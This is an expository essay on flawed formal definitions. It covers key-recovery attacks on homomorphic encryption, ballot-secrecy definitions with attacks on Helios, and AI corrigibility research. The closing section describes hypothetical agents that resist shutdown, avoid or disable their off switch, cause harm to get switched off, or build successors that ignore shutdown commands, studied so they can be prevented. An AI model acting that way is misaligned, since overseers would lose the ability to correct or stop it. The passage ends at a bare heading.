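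Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, give the example of hospitals that encrypt their patient records with a shared public key and upload them to a cloud service. The service computes a statistic from the ciphertexts, and whoever holds the secret key decrypts only the final result. No homomorphic scheme can meet Rackoff and Simon's stronger definition, because these schemes are designed to let encrypted messages be changed without being read. Designers therefore aimed for security against a passive attacker, who watches but never tampers.

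### Noise that stays in the answer

In the simplest version of these schemes, the secret key s is a list of numbers. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random list a of the same length and a small random error e, known as noise, and computes

b = ⟨s, a⟩ + m + e

where ⟨s, a⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Everyone keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number q. The ciphertext is a and b together, and the key's owner decrypts it by subtracting ⟨s, a⟩ from b, which leaves m + e. Without the noise, anyone with enough ciphertexts of known messages could find s with school algebra. With the noise, cryptographers believe the problem is hard.

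Exact schemes remove the noise at the end. If the sender multiplies every message by 100 before encrypting it, a 3 becomes 300, decrypts to perhaps 302 and rounds back to 3. But the noise grows with every computation, so a long calculation needs either a very large multiplier or bootstrapping, a slow procedure that shrinks the noise.

In *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, Cheon, Kim and colleagues proposed leaving the noise in. Measurements already contain errors and computers already round, so the proposal was to treat the noise as one more rounding error. Their 2017 scheme, called CKKS after its four designers, loses at most one bit more precision than unencrypted arithmetic and avoids much of the bootstrapping. Microsoft and IBM soon included it in their encryption libraries, and people used it for machine learning on encrypted data.

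CKKS meets IND-CPA under standard assumptions. That seemed to be enough, even against a passive attacker who knows the original data and the computation and also sees the decrypted result. In an exact scheme, anyone who knows the data and the computation can work out the result, so they learn nothing new from seeing it. The IND-CPA game could therefore leave out decryption for exact schemes without weakening the security guarantee.

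### One subtraction

With CKKS, the decrypted result is m + e, and an observer who also has the ciphertext can subtract it from b:

b − (m + e) = ⟨s, a⟩

Subtracting the decrypted result from the ciphertext removes the noise and leaves an equation for the key. Suppose q is 101 and the key is a single number, 7. The sender encrypts 30 with a = 20 and noise 2, so b is 140 + 30 + 2 = 172, which is 71 modulo 101. The decrypted result is 32, the message plus the noise. An observer who sees 20, 71 and 32 can compute 71 − 32 = 39 and solve 20 × key = 39 modulo 101, which gives 7. If the scheme had rounded the result to 30, the observer would have got 71 − 30 = 41, which still includes the unknown noise.

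Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but the structure of CKKS means that a single ciphertext and its result often provide enough equations to solve for the key. Li and Micciancio tried the attack on the main libraries that offered CKKS: HEAAN (from the scheme's designers), Microsoft's SEAL, IBM's HElib, and PALISADE. They computed variances and two functions common in machine learning, and ran each combination of settings 100 times. In most settings they recovered the key every time. Each run took at most about a minute, even though the estimated security level was well above 256 bits, which should have made recovering the key infeasible.

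The exceptions involved very large numbers, where rounding during decoding obscured the noise. Li and Micciancio showed that a slower method should work in theory in those cases, but they didn't run it because existing software couldn't handle it.

The libraries had implemented CKKS faithfully, and its security theorem is still true. The mistake was using IND-CPA for a scheme whose decrypted results contain information that an observer couldn't have computed. The time to discovery is three years, from the scheme's publication in 2017 to the first public version of the attack in 2020. The count starts in 2017 rather than 1982, when the definition was introduced, because the definition had no such gap for exact schemes, and the gap appeared only when CKKS changed what decryption returns.

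Li and Micciancio told the libraries' developers in early October 2020, before making the paper public. All the teams quickly agreed that the threat was serious. Some warned users to keep decrypted results private, and others changed the software. According to OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, the PALISADE team worked with Li and Micciancio on a version that adds random noise to each result, and released it before the attack became public. In *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020) discussed which applications the attack affects, and they extended their own library. The attack doesn't affect a hospital that decrypts its own results and shows them to nobody, for example.

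### A game with a restricted decryption oracle

Li and Micciancio also proposed a new definition, IND-CPA-D, in which the D stands for decryption. Its game runs as follows:

1. The challenger makes the keys, gives the attacker the public ones and secretly tosses a coin.
2. The attacker submits pairs of messages. The challenger encrypts the first or second message of every pair, depending on the coin, and records both messages and the ciphertext in a list.
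3. The attacker picks a computation and some ciphertexts from the list. The challenger carries out the computation on those ciphertexts, returns the new ciphertext and adds it to the list, along with the two results that the two sets of messages should give.
4. The attacker can ask for the decryption of any ciphertext in the list whose two recorded messages are the same.
5. The attacker guesses the coin.

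The old game has a single pair of messages and no steps 3 and 4. Step 4 needs its condition because decrypting a ciphertext whose two recorded messages differ would reveal the coin even in a perfect scheme. The oracle decrypts only ciphertexts the challenger produced by following the rules, which makes it much weaker than Rackoff and Simon's, which decrypts ciphertexts the attacker has made or altered. CKKS still fails, because the attacker can submit the pair (30, 30), ask for the decryption and solve for the key.

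Li and Micciancio proved that the old and new definitions are equivalent for exact schemes. Their proof replaces the decryption oracle with a lookup of the recorded message, which requires no key. The attacker can't detect the substitution as long as real decryption would have given the same answer.

Adding noise to each result makes CKKS harder to attack, but an observer who sees many decryptions of the same ciphertext can average the noise away. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add enough noise to provably meet IND-CPA-D, based on the largest error a computation could produce. The extra noise makes results less precise. According to OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption*, the library, which succeeded PALISADE, offers a provably secure mode but doesn't use it by default. The default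 setting tolerates at least 128 decryptions of the same or related ciphertexts, and in practice at least 10,000.

### Exact schemes that sometimes make mistakes

After 2020 people widely believed that only approximate schemes had this problem. The PALISADE team told users in its announcement that the old definition was still safe for any scheme with exact decryption. In January 2024 Cheon, Choe and colleagues pointed out that the equivalence proof holds only if the chance of a wrong answer is negligible. Almost all competitive implementations of exact schemes allowed a larger chance in order to run faster. Cheon and colleagues used the resulting errors to break the default version of BFV, one of the main exact schemes, in OpenFHE. They also simulated an attack on TFHE-rs, a library from the company Zama. The real attack would have needed too much computation for an ordinary desktop computer.

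Cheon and colleagues call the claim of equivalence erroneous. But Li and Micciancio's formal definition of a correct scheme included the condition about negligible errors, so their lemma holds. People overlooked that condition when they applied the lemma to software that didn't meet it.

*On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* (Checri, Sirdey and colleagues) independently showed how an attacker can cause errors deliberately. For example, in a scheme that encrypts single bits with q = 1,000, an encryption of 0 decrypts to 0 if its noise is below 250 in size and to 1 if the noise is somewhat larger. The attacker repeatedly adds an encryption of 0 to itself. If the sum of 35 copies still decrypts to 0 and the sum of 36 decrypts to 1, the original noise was 7 in size, since 35 × 7 = 245 and 36 × 7 = 252. Combining two such ciphertexts shows whether their noise has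 the same sign. With enough ciphertexts whose noise has the same sign, the attacker has two candidate sets of equations, one of which gives the key.

The IND-CPA-D game allows every request in this attack. Checri and colleagues recovered full keys from exact schemes in SEAL, OpenFHE, Lattigo and TFHElib, typically in less than an hour on a laptop, using a few thousand ciphertexts and up to about a million computations and decryptions. The attack didn't work on HElib, which tracks an upper bound on the noise and gives no output if that bound gets too high.

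### Attack or misuse?

Some of the libraries' developers objected to the attacks because nobody doing honest statistics adds a ciphertext to itself until the answer is wrong. OpenFHE chooses its parameters after the programmer specifies how many additions the program will perform. A reply in the forum thread *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks* attributes the attacks to a wrong number at this step. Doubling a ciphertext n times gives the sum of 2ⁿ copies, so the programmer should have specified 2ⁿ additions instead of n. The reply also concedes that OpenFHE did not give programmers a sufficiently detailed way to describe a computation.

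Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about an attack by Guo and others on OpenFHE's protected version of CKKS. The attackers let the library estimate the noise for one computation, then ran a different one. Alexandru and colleagues call this misuse but acknowledge that IND-CPA-D allows the attack. Meeting that definition for every possible computation often requires impractically large parameters, so they proposed application-aware definitions, which tie the guarantee to the computations a particular application needs. Micciancio, one of the co-authors, had helped write IND-CPA-D.

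Li and Micciancio's game already returns an error when the attacker requests a computation that the scheme doesn't support. The dispute is largely about who has to enforce that limit. An application-aware definition better reflects how people choose parameters, but it makes programmers responsible for describing their programs correctly, and a mistake could expose the key. HElib's response to the attack suggests that libraries can do some of this checking. That seems safer than relying on every programmer to know about the problem, especially when the library offers no precise way to describe the program.

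### Stronger versions and lower error rates

Since then researchers have found uses for which IND-CPA-D is too weak. In its game the challenger picks the random numbers for each encryption. In real applications users often encrypt their own data and can choose those numbers, even if they must prove that a ciphertext has the right form. *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (Bernard, Joye and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap with a scheme that encrypts the wrong bit whenever a long random string is all zeros. This practically never happens by chance, so the scheme meets IND-CPA-D, but a dishonest user can choose the zeros. The paper's stronger definition, sIND-CPA-D, adds an oracle that encrypts with randomness chosen by the attacker.

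Bernard and colleagues also take a side in the argument about misuse. They don't count it as an attack if someone makes the noise overflow by multiplying a ciphertext by a large number, because an honest computation would have used bootstrapping to keep the noise down.

In *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) found another problem with randomness and proposed their own extension, IND-CPA-DR. They also recovered keys within 10 minutes from every existing version of a faster form of bootstrapping. Lowering the error rate, the usual defence since 2024, doesn't stop their attack, because it works even when bootstrapping errors are negligibly rare. They proposed a fix that adds almost no computing time.

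Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes* that a scheme can't meet IND-CPA-D if its method of adding encrypted messages is a linear operation on the ciphertexts. This covers the basic versions of most schemes in practical use, including CKKS and BFV, unless bootstrapping immediately follows every addition. They also recovered the full key from a hardened variant of CKKS in OpenFHE within hours on a laptop. Some practical schemes can still meet IND-CPA-D, whereas none could meet the first definition of non-resignability for signatures, but the theorem rules out the simplest and fastest way of using the schemes it covers.

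Zama has changed its software to suit the new definitions. *tfhe 1.7.0*, the documentation for a 2026 release of Zama's TFHE-rs, gives a default error probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, chosen with IND-CPA-D in mind. The earlier setting was 2⁻⁶⁴. Zama estimates that lowering the probability this much would normally at least double the computing time, but Bernard and colleagues at Zama found a way to do it with no noticeable slowdown.

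An error rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ is too low to measure by waiting for errors, so cryptographers calculate it from a model of how noise accumulates. The security argument therefore depends on that model. In *Concrete Estimation of Correctness and IND-CPA-D Security for FHE*, Ballandras, Orfila and Tap (2026) tested the usual model with a simulation method designed for very rare events. They found strong experimental evidence that it overestimates the risk for TFHE, the scheme behind Zama's library.

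Zama plans to submit TFHE to NIST with a proof that it meets the stronger sIND-CPA-D. Smart (2026) explained in a January presentation, *TFHE (FHE), ZHEnith (ZK) and Nexus (MPC)*, that a low error rate isn't enough for this. The software must also randomise the ciphertexts before each computation, which conflicts with letting outsiders verify a computation by repeating it. Zama's solution relies on a random oracle, the same idealised hash function that appears in the proofs about signatures.

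## Definitions of the secret ballot

A secret ballot means that nobody should learn how a person voted. Cryptographers have been writing formal definitions of this requirement since the 1980s, for elections that rely on encryption. In 2015, five cryptographers compared the definitions in use and found none satisfactory.

Ballot secrecy is hard to define because an election has to reveal its result, which can show how people voted. If five committee members vote on a proposal and the result is five to nothing, everyone knows how everyone voted, however good the encryption. If the result is four to one, the member who voted against knows how the other four voted. A definition therefore has to allow whatever the result reveals and forbid anything more. This is harder than allowing for a message's length in the two-message game, because what a result reveals depends on how people voted, on the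 counting rule and on any ballots the attacker cast.

Under some counting rules, the result can reveal how individuals voted. If three shareholders have 5, 3 and 1 votes, every possible total of yes votes shows who voted yes. A total of 6, for example, can only come from the holders of 5 and 1. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate definition for weighted votes.

### Copied ballots in Helios

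Helios is a web-based voting system that cryptographers' professional association uses to elect its board. The voter's browser encrypts a 1 for the chosen candidate and a 0 for each of the others, and attaches a proof that the ballot is valid. The ballot then appears on a public web page, the bulletin board, next to the voter's name or pseudonym. Helios uses a homomorphic form of ElGamal encryption, so anyone can add up the encrypted votes. The trustees who share the secret key decrypt only the totals and publish a proof that they decrypted them correctly.

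*Attacking and fixing Helios* (Cortier and Smyth, 2011) showed that a Helios voter could copy someone else's ballot. Suppose the only voters are Alice, Bob and Mallory. Mallory takes Alice's encrypted ballot from the bulletin board and submits it as her own, without knowing what it contains. Whichever candidate gets at least two votes is Alice's choice, and Mallory can then work out Bob's vote too. Shoup had left the problem of exact duplicates to the designers of larger systems, and Helios had no protection against them. Rejecting exact duplicates would not have been enough, because Mallory could also swap the encrypted entries for two candidates to make a different valid ballot.

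In a bigger election the attacker needs accomplices. Cortier and Smyth used figures from French elections to estimate how many. At an average polling station in Aulnay-sous-Bois, they expected 291 of 832 registered voters to take part and a medium-sized party to get 38 votes. If Alice voted for that party, 19 copies of her ballot would raise its total by half. The accomplices could be people who had not planned to vote. Cortier and Smyth admit that this model is naive, but that hardly matters at some rural polling stations because they have so few voters. The two smallest in the district of Toul had 8 and 16.

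Two earlier studies had concluded that Helios kept votes secret under certain conditions. Cortier and Smyth think one went wrong because its methods were informal and the other because it considered only particular scenarios. A formal definition that catches the attack already existed. It requires that an attacker can't tell whether Alice and Bob have swapped votes, but when Mallory copies one of their votes, a swap changes the result. Researchers had applied this definition to several other voting systems but not to Helios, so the fault lay in the analyses, not the definition.

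Cortier and Smyth proposed rejecting any ballot that contains a ciphertext already on the board, and proved that this restores secrecy in their model. Carleton College's *Cortier/Smyth Attack* describes a later, successful replication of the attack and reports no sign of a fix in versions 3 and 4 of Helios.

### Too weak, too strong, too limited

After the attack, *Adapting Helios for provable ballot secrecy* (Bernhard, Cortier and colleagues, 2011) gave a new definition for a repaired Helios, and several others followed. *SoK* (Bernhard, Cortier and colleagues, 2015) then compared game-based definitions from 12 papers. It judged four too weak, one too strong and seven too limited. It found no error in these seven, but each couldn't handle some ordinary elections or some breaches of privacy. Seven of the 12 papers share at least one author with *SoK*.

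Josh Benaloh's 1987 definition is one of those they called too limited. The attacker names two possible votes for each honest voter, the challenger uses either all the first votes or all the second, and the attacker has to guess which. To keep the test fair, both sets of honest votes must give the same result. In an election that announces only the winner and gives ties to candidate A, the attacker can name A and A as the first set and A and B as the second, since A wins either way. If the attacker then votes for B, A still wins with the first set, but B wins with the second. The attacker can therefore win the game whatever encryption the scheme uses, so no election that announces only the winner can satisfy the definition.

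A 2012 definition of ballot privacy was too weak. It was meant to cover systems such as Helios, which publish a proof that the votes were counted correctly. In the definition's game, the attacker sees either the real ballots or fake ones that contain different votes, and the challenger always announces the result of the real ballots. A genuine proof would not match the fake ballots, so a program called a simulator makes up a proof that appears to match them. A scheme is private under this definition if the attacker can't tell whether the ballots are real or fake.

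This simulator is given the real votes, so even a scheme that publishes everybody's vote can satisfy the definition. For example, a scheme's "proof" could include a list of how everyone voted. In the real situation, the list correctly shows that Alice's ballot contains a yes. In the fake one, her ballot contains a no, but the simulator still lists it as a yes, and the attacker can't open the ballot to check. The two situations therefore look the same to the attacker.

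David Bernhard and Ben Smyth proposed a replacement in 2013 that closed this gap and turned out to be too strong. It has no simulator. When the two sets of votes differ, the challenger announces the result of the first set with its genuine proof, whichever ballots are on the board. An attacker needs only one voter, whose first vote is yes and second is no:

1. The challenger announces one yes vote and publishes the proof.
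2. The attacker runs the public check that any observer can run.
3. If the board holds the yes ballot, the check succeeds. If it holds the no ballot, the check fails, because in a verifiable election only one result can pass for a given set of ballots.

The attacker always guesses correctly, so no verifiable system can satisfy the definition. Any system that satisfies it must let the authorities announce any result with the right number of votes. It took two years to find this flaw.

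Most of the earlier definitions missed a harm, and the obvious remedy was a stricter definition. With the secret ballot, a stricter definition excluded every system that let people check the count, even though voters have good reason to want to check it. No formal standard settles which systems should pass, so people can only appeal to examples on which nearly everyone agrees. They need examples of systems that should pass and of systems that should fail, as would anyone trying to define honesty, another social concept. Bernhard and colleagues published a set of deliberately insecure schemes that any definition should reject. They also checked that their own definition accepts a version of Helios that removes copied ballots.

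The same two errors appear in definitions of receipt-freeness, the property that voters can't get evidence that would prove to a vote buyer or coercer how they voted. *A critique of game-based definitions of receipt-freeness for voting* (Fraser, Quaglia and Smyth, 2019) examines three such definitions. Two accept schemes that reveal exactly how people voted, and all three wrongly exclude some schemes.

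### BPRIV

The definition that Bernhard and colleagues proposed is called BPRIV. Its game keeps two ballot boxes, one real and one fake:

1. The challenger makes the keys and secretly tosses a coin to decide which box the attacker can see.
2. The attacker names two votes for each honest voter. A ballot with the first vote goes into the real box and one with the second goes into the fake box.
3. The attacker can also submit ballots of its own. If a ballot is valid, it goes into both boxes.
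4. The challenger announces the result of the real box. An attacker who is looking at the real box also gets the genuine proof of correct counting. One who is looking at the fake box gets a simulated proof.
5. The attacker guesses which box it saw.

A scheme satisfies BPRIV if there is a simulator for which every realistic attacker A has only a negligible advantage:

| Pr[A answers "fake" when the box is fake] − Pr[A answers "fake" when the box is real] |

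BPRIV's simulator receives only the fake box and the announced result, unlike the 2012 simulator. Suppose again that a scheme publishes a list of votes, and the attacker has Alice vote yes and Bob no in the real box, and the reverse in the fake one. The result shows one yes and one no but not who cast which, so the simulator can't reliably forge the list. BPRIV also catches copied ballots. Suppose the votes are the same, and the attacker casts a copy of Alice's ballot from the visible box. The copy is a yes if that box is real, which makes the result two to one for yes, and a no if it is fake, which makes the result two to one against.

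BPRIV needs a companion condition because it does not require the announced result to be correct. Suppose the counting software discards the first ballot if it is a yes. If ten people vote and the result contains only nine votes, everyone knows that the first person voted yes. The scheme can still satisfy BPRIV, because the result comes from the real box in both situations. Bernhard and colleagues therefore require strong consistency, meaning that the result must be exactly what the counting rule gives for the votes in the box. A third condition requires the system to accept every honest ballot.

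A scheme that meets all three conditions provably reveals no more than a trusted person who collects the votes and announces the result. The same kind of comparison with an ideal system repaired the definition of quantum keys. The proof is better evidence for BPRIV than its success on the test cases, because the proof covers schemes that nobody has thought of. But it holds only in a model that assumes the ballot box is honest.

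### The honest ballot box

In the BPRIV game, the challenger puts every honest voter's ballot into the box, and the attacker can't remove it. Real systems split the decryption key among several trustees so that voters don't have to trust the server that collects the ballots. Cortier and Lallemand (2018), in *Voting*, showed that a dishonest server can exploit this difference to learn how someone voted. In the simplest system, voters send encrypted votes to a server, which passes them to the trustees for counting. A dishonest server can keep Alice's ballot and replace all the others with votes of its own choosing. When the trustees announce the result, the server subtracts the votes it made up and is left with Alice's, without ever needing the key. Some polling stations have only about 20 voters, so the server would have few ballots to replace.

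Cortier and Lallemand generalised this by proving that a private voting system must also be individually verifiable, which in their formal version means that the result includes every honest voter's vote. Their proof shows that any way of losing votes unnoticed can be used to break privacy. Suppose that either Alice votes yes and Bob casts a blank ballot, or the reverse. Both cases give one yes vote, so a private system must hide which happened. An attacker who can make Alice's ballot disappear sees no yes votes in the result in the first case and one in the second, and so learns how both voted.

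The theorem assumes that the same people are trusted for both privacy and verifiability, and that the counting rule lets officials add up subtotals. It doesn't cover systems that use anonymous channels. Within those limits, it contradicts the common view that privacy and verifiability conflict. Cortier and Lallemand point out that French guidance on electronic voting required only privacy, which they argue can't be achieved without verifiability.

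Researchers had been able to prove systems private without modelling any checks by voters because their definitions assumed an honest ballot box. Bernhard and Smyth (2014), in *Ballot secrecy with malicious bulletin boards*, had already pointed this out, 27 years after Benaloh's definition. According to Cortier and Lallemand, some researchers knew that a dishonest box could isolate one voter, and assumed an honest one to avoid the problem. The 2015 survey states the assumption openly, but Cortier and Lallemand doubt that anyone had explained it to voters or election authorities.

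Peter Rønne found an attack on Helios, first described in print in 2017, that works even after the fix for copied ballots. The attacker intercepts Alice's first ballot before it reaches the board. Alice thinks something went wrong and votes again. The attacker then submits her first ballot under another name. The two ballots contain the same vote, but Helios encrypted them separately, so they don't look like copies. The 2015 proof is still correct, because its model assumes that every ballot reaches the board.

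### Definitions for a dishonest server

An attacker who fully controls the box can always isolate one voter, so simply removing the assumption from Benaloh's game makes every system fail. In Bernhard and Smyth's 2014 definition, the game instead counts the votes only if the honest ballots left on the board would give the same totals in both situations. Cortier and Lallemand found that this definition was both too weak and too strong. It accepts the simplest system because it ignores what the server learns by removing ballots. It also rejects systems that let people change their vote, because it compares all of a voter's ballots even though only the last one counts.

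Cortier and Lallemand's alternative counts the votes only if every honest voter has made whatever checks the system provides. They compared the definitions on five systems:

| System | Benaloh (1987), honest box | Bernhard and Smyth (2014) | Cortier and Lallemand (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest system | Private | Private | Not private |
| Helios | Private | Not private | Not private |
| Belenios, which adds voters' signatures to Helios | Private | Not private | Private |
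| Civitas | Private | Private | Private |
| Neuchâtel, a Swiss system | Private | Private | Not private |

They call their own assumption that everybody checks "highly unrealistic". Cortier, Lallemand and Warinschi, in *Fifty Shades of Ballot Privacy* (2020), concluded that no single definition was enough, because the privacy a system offers depends on what its users do. A dishonest Helios server can cast ballots for people who stay at home and replace the ballots of people who don't check, so Alice's vote is mixed with fewer honest ones. In Civitas the server can drop unchecked ballots but can't replace them. Cortier and her colleagues therefore turned BPRIV into a family of definitions, each of which specifies what the server can change. This seems better than a single verdict, since an election authority can learn from it what its voters have to do. All of the definitions still assume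 that the trustees count honestly and that everyone sees the same board. Fraser and Quaglia, in *Protecting the Privacy of Voters* (2020), extended another definition to cover a dishonest ballot box and counting shared among several trustees.

Cortier, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) published the first computer-checked proof of ballot privacy, for the Helios family, in *Machine-Checked Proofs of Privacy for Electronic Voting Protocols*. The proof could not have exposed Rønne's attack, because its definition still assumed an honest ballot box. Machine checking can still reveal unstated assumptions. A later analysis of Belenios, *Machine-checked proofs of privacy and verifiability for electronic voting* (2018), found a trust assumption missing from the existing pen-and-paper proof. By then, Belenios had been used in more than 200 elections.

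The definitions for dishonest servers also excluded some reasonable systems, because they assumed that voters check their ballots before the count. In some systems, such as Selene, voters can check only after the result is out. *Machine-Checked Proofs of Privacy Against Malicious Boards for Selene & Co* (2022) introduced a definition that allows for this and used it to give the first proof of Selene's privacy against realistic attackers. In the journal version, Drăgan, Dupressoir and colleagues (2023) proved that Belenios satisfies the new definition too.

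## Corrigibility in the off-switch game

An AI agent that maximises some score can usually score higher by staying switched on, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build a powerful agent that has no such reason. They called an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
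2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds new agents.

Corrigibility, like ballot secrecy, is easier to recognise than to define. Soares and colleagues expected that one obvious approach, penalising deception in the agent's goals, would fail, because an agent that still stood to gain from misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. The system itself would be searching for gaps in the definition, as an outside attacker does in cryptography.

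They therefore studied a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. They wanted a utility function that makes the agent:

1. shut down if someone presses the button
2. have no incentive to prevent the press
3. have no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to
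4. build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal

### Compensation for being switched off

If an agent values normal operation at 10 and shutting down after a button press at 3, it will try to prevent the press. If it values shutting down at 20 instead, it will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing harm until the programmers press the button. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) suggests making an AI indifferent between the two outcomes. Its example is a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns on people. A very capable AI could take control of the detonator or the guard, unless it didn't care whether the explosion happened.

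Soares and colleagues analysed a variation on this idea. The agent takes an action a, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses, its utility is U_N, which describes its normal goal. If somebody does, its utility is U_S + f(a), where U_S rewards shutting down and

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

E is the expected value. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. In advance, the agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when it sees a press, and that it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal just to make a press more or less likely.

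The formula fails the fourth requirement, though. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery. A careful version obeys shutdown commands and is worth 99 in normal operation. A quicker version is worth 100 but ignores shutdown commands, so if someone presses the button, the machines keep running and U_S is −1,000 instead of 0. After a press, the agent gets 0 + (99 − 0) = 99 with the careful version and −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 with the quicker one. The compensation cancels the penalty, so the agent prefers the quicker version because it is worth one point more.

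The formula also gives the agent a reason to press its own button after bad news. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected payoff is 5. But it can first build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of the unpressed case is 10, and the compensation raises the pressed case to 10 too. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to doing damage after any disappointment, so that people press the button for it.

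Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem seemed harder, because the method depends on the cancellation. The LessWrong page *Utility indifference* describes another version of the formula, now also thought to be flawed, and recommends suspicion of anything that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function. It was also unclear what "shut down" should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. The 2015 paper concluded that no known proposal met all five requirements.

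### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot learns something about its goal.

The robot has one action in mind and three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell the human its plan and wait, and the human then either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human, who knows which:

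| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −8 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless human | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem generalises this by showing that, if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the amount the good cases add to the expected value or the amount the bad cases subtract from it, whichever is smaller. Here these amounts are 5 and 4, so Δ is 4, which is the difference in expected value between waiting and acting at once.

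The theorem assumes that the human knows the action's true value and always decides accordingly. It also assumes that the robot is trying to maximise the human's utility and has sound beliefs about that utility. The game lasts one round, asking the human does not reduce utility, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

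They relaxed the assumption about the human. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

½ × 10(1 − e) + ½ × (−8)e = 5 − 9e

Waiting is worth more than 1, the value of acting at once, only if the human's error rate e is below 4/9, or about 44%. At 50% the human is choosing at random, and waiting is worth just 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which can switch the robot off but gives it no information. If the robot is already certain that the action is worth +10, waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so any chance of error makes it better to bypass the human. The researchers think this is sometimes right, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

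In their own model of error, the human is less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × (how strongly the human's decisions track the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

A robot therefore defers more readily when it is unsure and the human is reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly found, in a different model, that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

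Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that exaggerates its uncertainty is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot gets more actions to choose from.

*The Off-Switch Game* describes its theorem as exactly analogous to the result that free information never has negative expected value. But the philosopher Sven Neth argued in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) that an AI agent might not defer to humans.

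### The 5% case

The robot in the off-switch game may not know what the human wants, but it is never wrong about how to work it out. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, removed that assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example the human is one of two types, with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second, and a safe action is worth 1 to both. The robot doesn't know the human's type but can learn about it from the human's orders. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 to the first type and 54 to the second.

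A robot with this error prefers the risky action whichever type the human is. The human's orders are still evidence about the type, but the type no longer affects the robot's decision. The disaster happens when the robot has the error and the human is the second type, with probability 10% × 50% = 5%. It has a value of −50, so it contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, and the human should expect a loss whatever orders they give.

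Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. When the human orders a shutdown, the faulty robot compares a value of 0 for stopping with at least 2 for continuing, so it continues.

Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can now order the safe action and, if the robot starts the risky one anyway, order a shutdown. The payoff is 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, so the expected value is 0.9.

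This works only if the robot can't avoid the button. If it can reach the same goal by a route on which nobody can give a shutdown order, the faulty robot takes that route and the 5% case costs 50 again. Carey tried two remedies:

- Give the robot a large reward for shutting down. Working robots then shut down too, and the human gets nothing.
- Pay the robot whatever it would have expected to earn by continuing from the point where it can receive the order. This works if avoiding the button costs the robot something. But if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain, for example because the robot can reuse the button's parts, the robot avoids it.

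The theorem is still true, but it assumes that the robot draws correct conclusions from the human's actions, and a robot with a sign error doesn't. Carey says a faulty prior belief would have the same effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the robot's model as future work. Soares and colleagues had made the general point in 2015, before the theorem existed. They imagined an agent programmed to maximise people's internal satisfaction but unsure what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

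Carey's numbers are artificial, but the objection is serious. People want a shutdown button for when something else has gone wrong, and the theorem covers only robots in which nothing has gone wrong. Carey recommends a shutdown module that is small enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors, and that the system has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks it should be possible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

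### Judging what the agent does

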